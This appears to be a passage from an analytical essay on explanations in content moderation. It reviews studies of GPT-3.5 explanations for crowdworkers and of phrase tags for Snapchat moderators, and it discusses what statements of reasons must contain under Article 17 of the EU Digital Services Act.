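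Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points, but their other figures suggest there was no gain. They give an accuracy of 56.4 percent with these explanations. Subtracting the reported gain of 7.2 points from 64.1 percent gives 56.9 percent for the group without explanations. One reason for the poor result is that GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. When an explanation described one of these posts as harmless, 39.8 percent of participants judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no explanation. A current language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but any it made could mislead people in the same way.

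The explanations also raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Seeing only the name of the targeted group raised it almost as much. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to extra thought, because reading one or two extra words doesn't take four seconds. But the name alone didn't make people more accurate, and 56 percent of those who saw it found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 percent of those who read full explanations.

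### Faster decisions at Snapchat

Calabrese and colleagues asked whether explanations could save time for professional moderators, who already know the policy. Twenty-five moderators each judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the relevant phrases. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags marked "immigrants" as the target and protected group, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

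The general descriptions made no difference to speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of the average of 18.14 seconds, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Accuracy did not change significantly in either case. With tags, 36 percent of the moderators became significantly faster and 12 percent became slower. All the slower ones had started with the tagged posts, so they may have still been getting used to unfamiliar material. Afterwards, 84 percent preferred the tags. For the general descriptions, 80 percent said they had looked at them only when in doubt, and 12 percent said they had ignored them.

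The tags came from a human-annotated dataset because the best available model for producing them reached an F1 score of only about 53 percent. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately attached wrong explanations to a tenth of the posts and included another tenth that broke no rule. The moderators' accuracy did not fall significantly on these posts, whereas the crowdworkers who read GPT-3.5's explanations were sometimes misled. Experience may keep moderators from being misled, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

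To test whether faithfulness itself helps moderators, researchers would have to explain the same flags in two ways, one faithful and one equally convincing but false, and compare how often moderators overruled the mistaken flags.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers removed posts, posts that a platform makes less visible, and suspended accounts. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a compliance firm's copy of the text, hosting services must give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" if they impose such a restriction because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a software vendor's summary, lists what the statement must contain:

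- the decision;
- the legal ground, or the clause of the terms that the post broke;
- the facts and circumstances on which the platform relied;
- whether it used automated means to detect the content or to decide;
- how the user can challenge the decision, through the platform's complaint system, an out-of-court body or the courts.

Platforms' statements also go into a public database that the European Commission runs, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes.

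A platform must therefore disclose that a classifier found the post or decided what happened to it. Logora's list does not require the platform to reveal the classifier's score, its threshold or the words that affected its output. Whether the platform should also provide a word score, a counterfactual edit or a concept effect is therefore a question for analysis rather than legal interpretation.

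How useful an explanation is depends largely on who made the decision. If a moderator reviewed the post and removed it for her own reasons, an explanation of the classifier's score shows only how the post reached her. The case for disclosing the classifier's reasons is strongest when it decided alone, because there are no other reasons to give.

Word scores would add little to the statement, because an author who reads that "Muslim" contributed 0.485 still doesn't know which rule she supposedly broke or whether different wording would have passed. Tags like those at Snapchat are closer to what Article 17 requires, because they connect a phrase to a rule. But if a second model adds the tags after the verdict, as with Hive's explanations, they may not reflect what the classifier relied on.

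A counterfactual edit would give a user whose post was flagged a claim she could test, provided the platform kept the version of the classifier that flagged it. The edit would help her appeal if it changed something the rule doesn't mention. Letting users submit a few edits of their own would be fairer than sending them one the platform chose. But it would also let spammers and harassers test a few posts against the classifier, so a platform might reserve it for people who appeal.

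The average effect of a concept suits an audit better than a personal notice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual explanations don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess racial bias. An audit could supply that evidence, and an author whose post mentions the group studied could cite it in her appeal.
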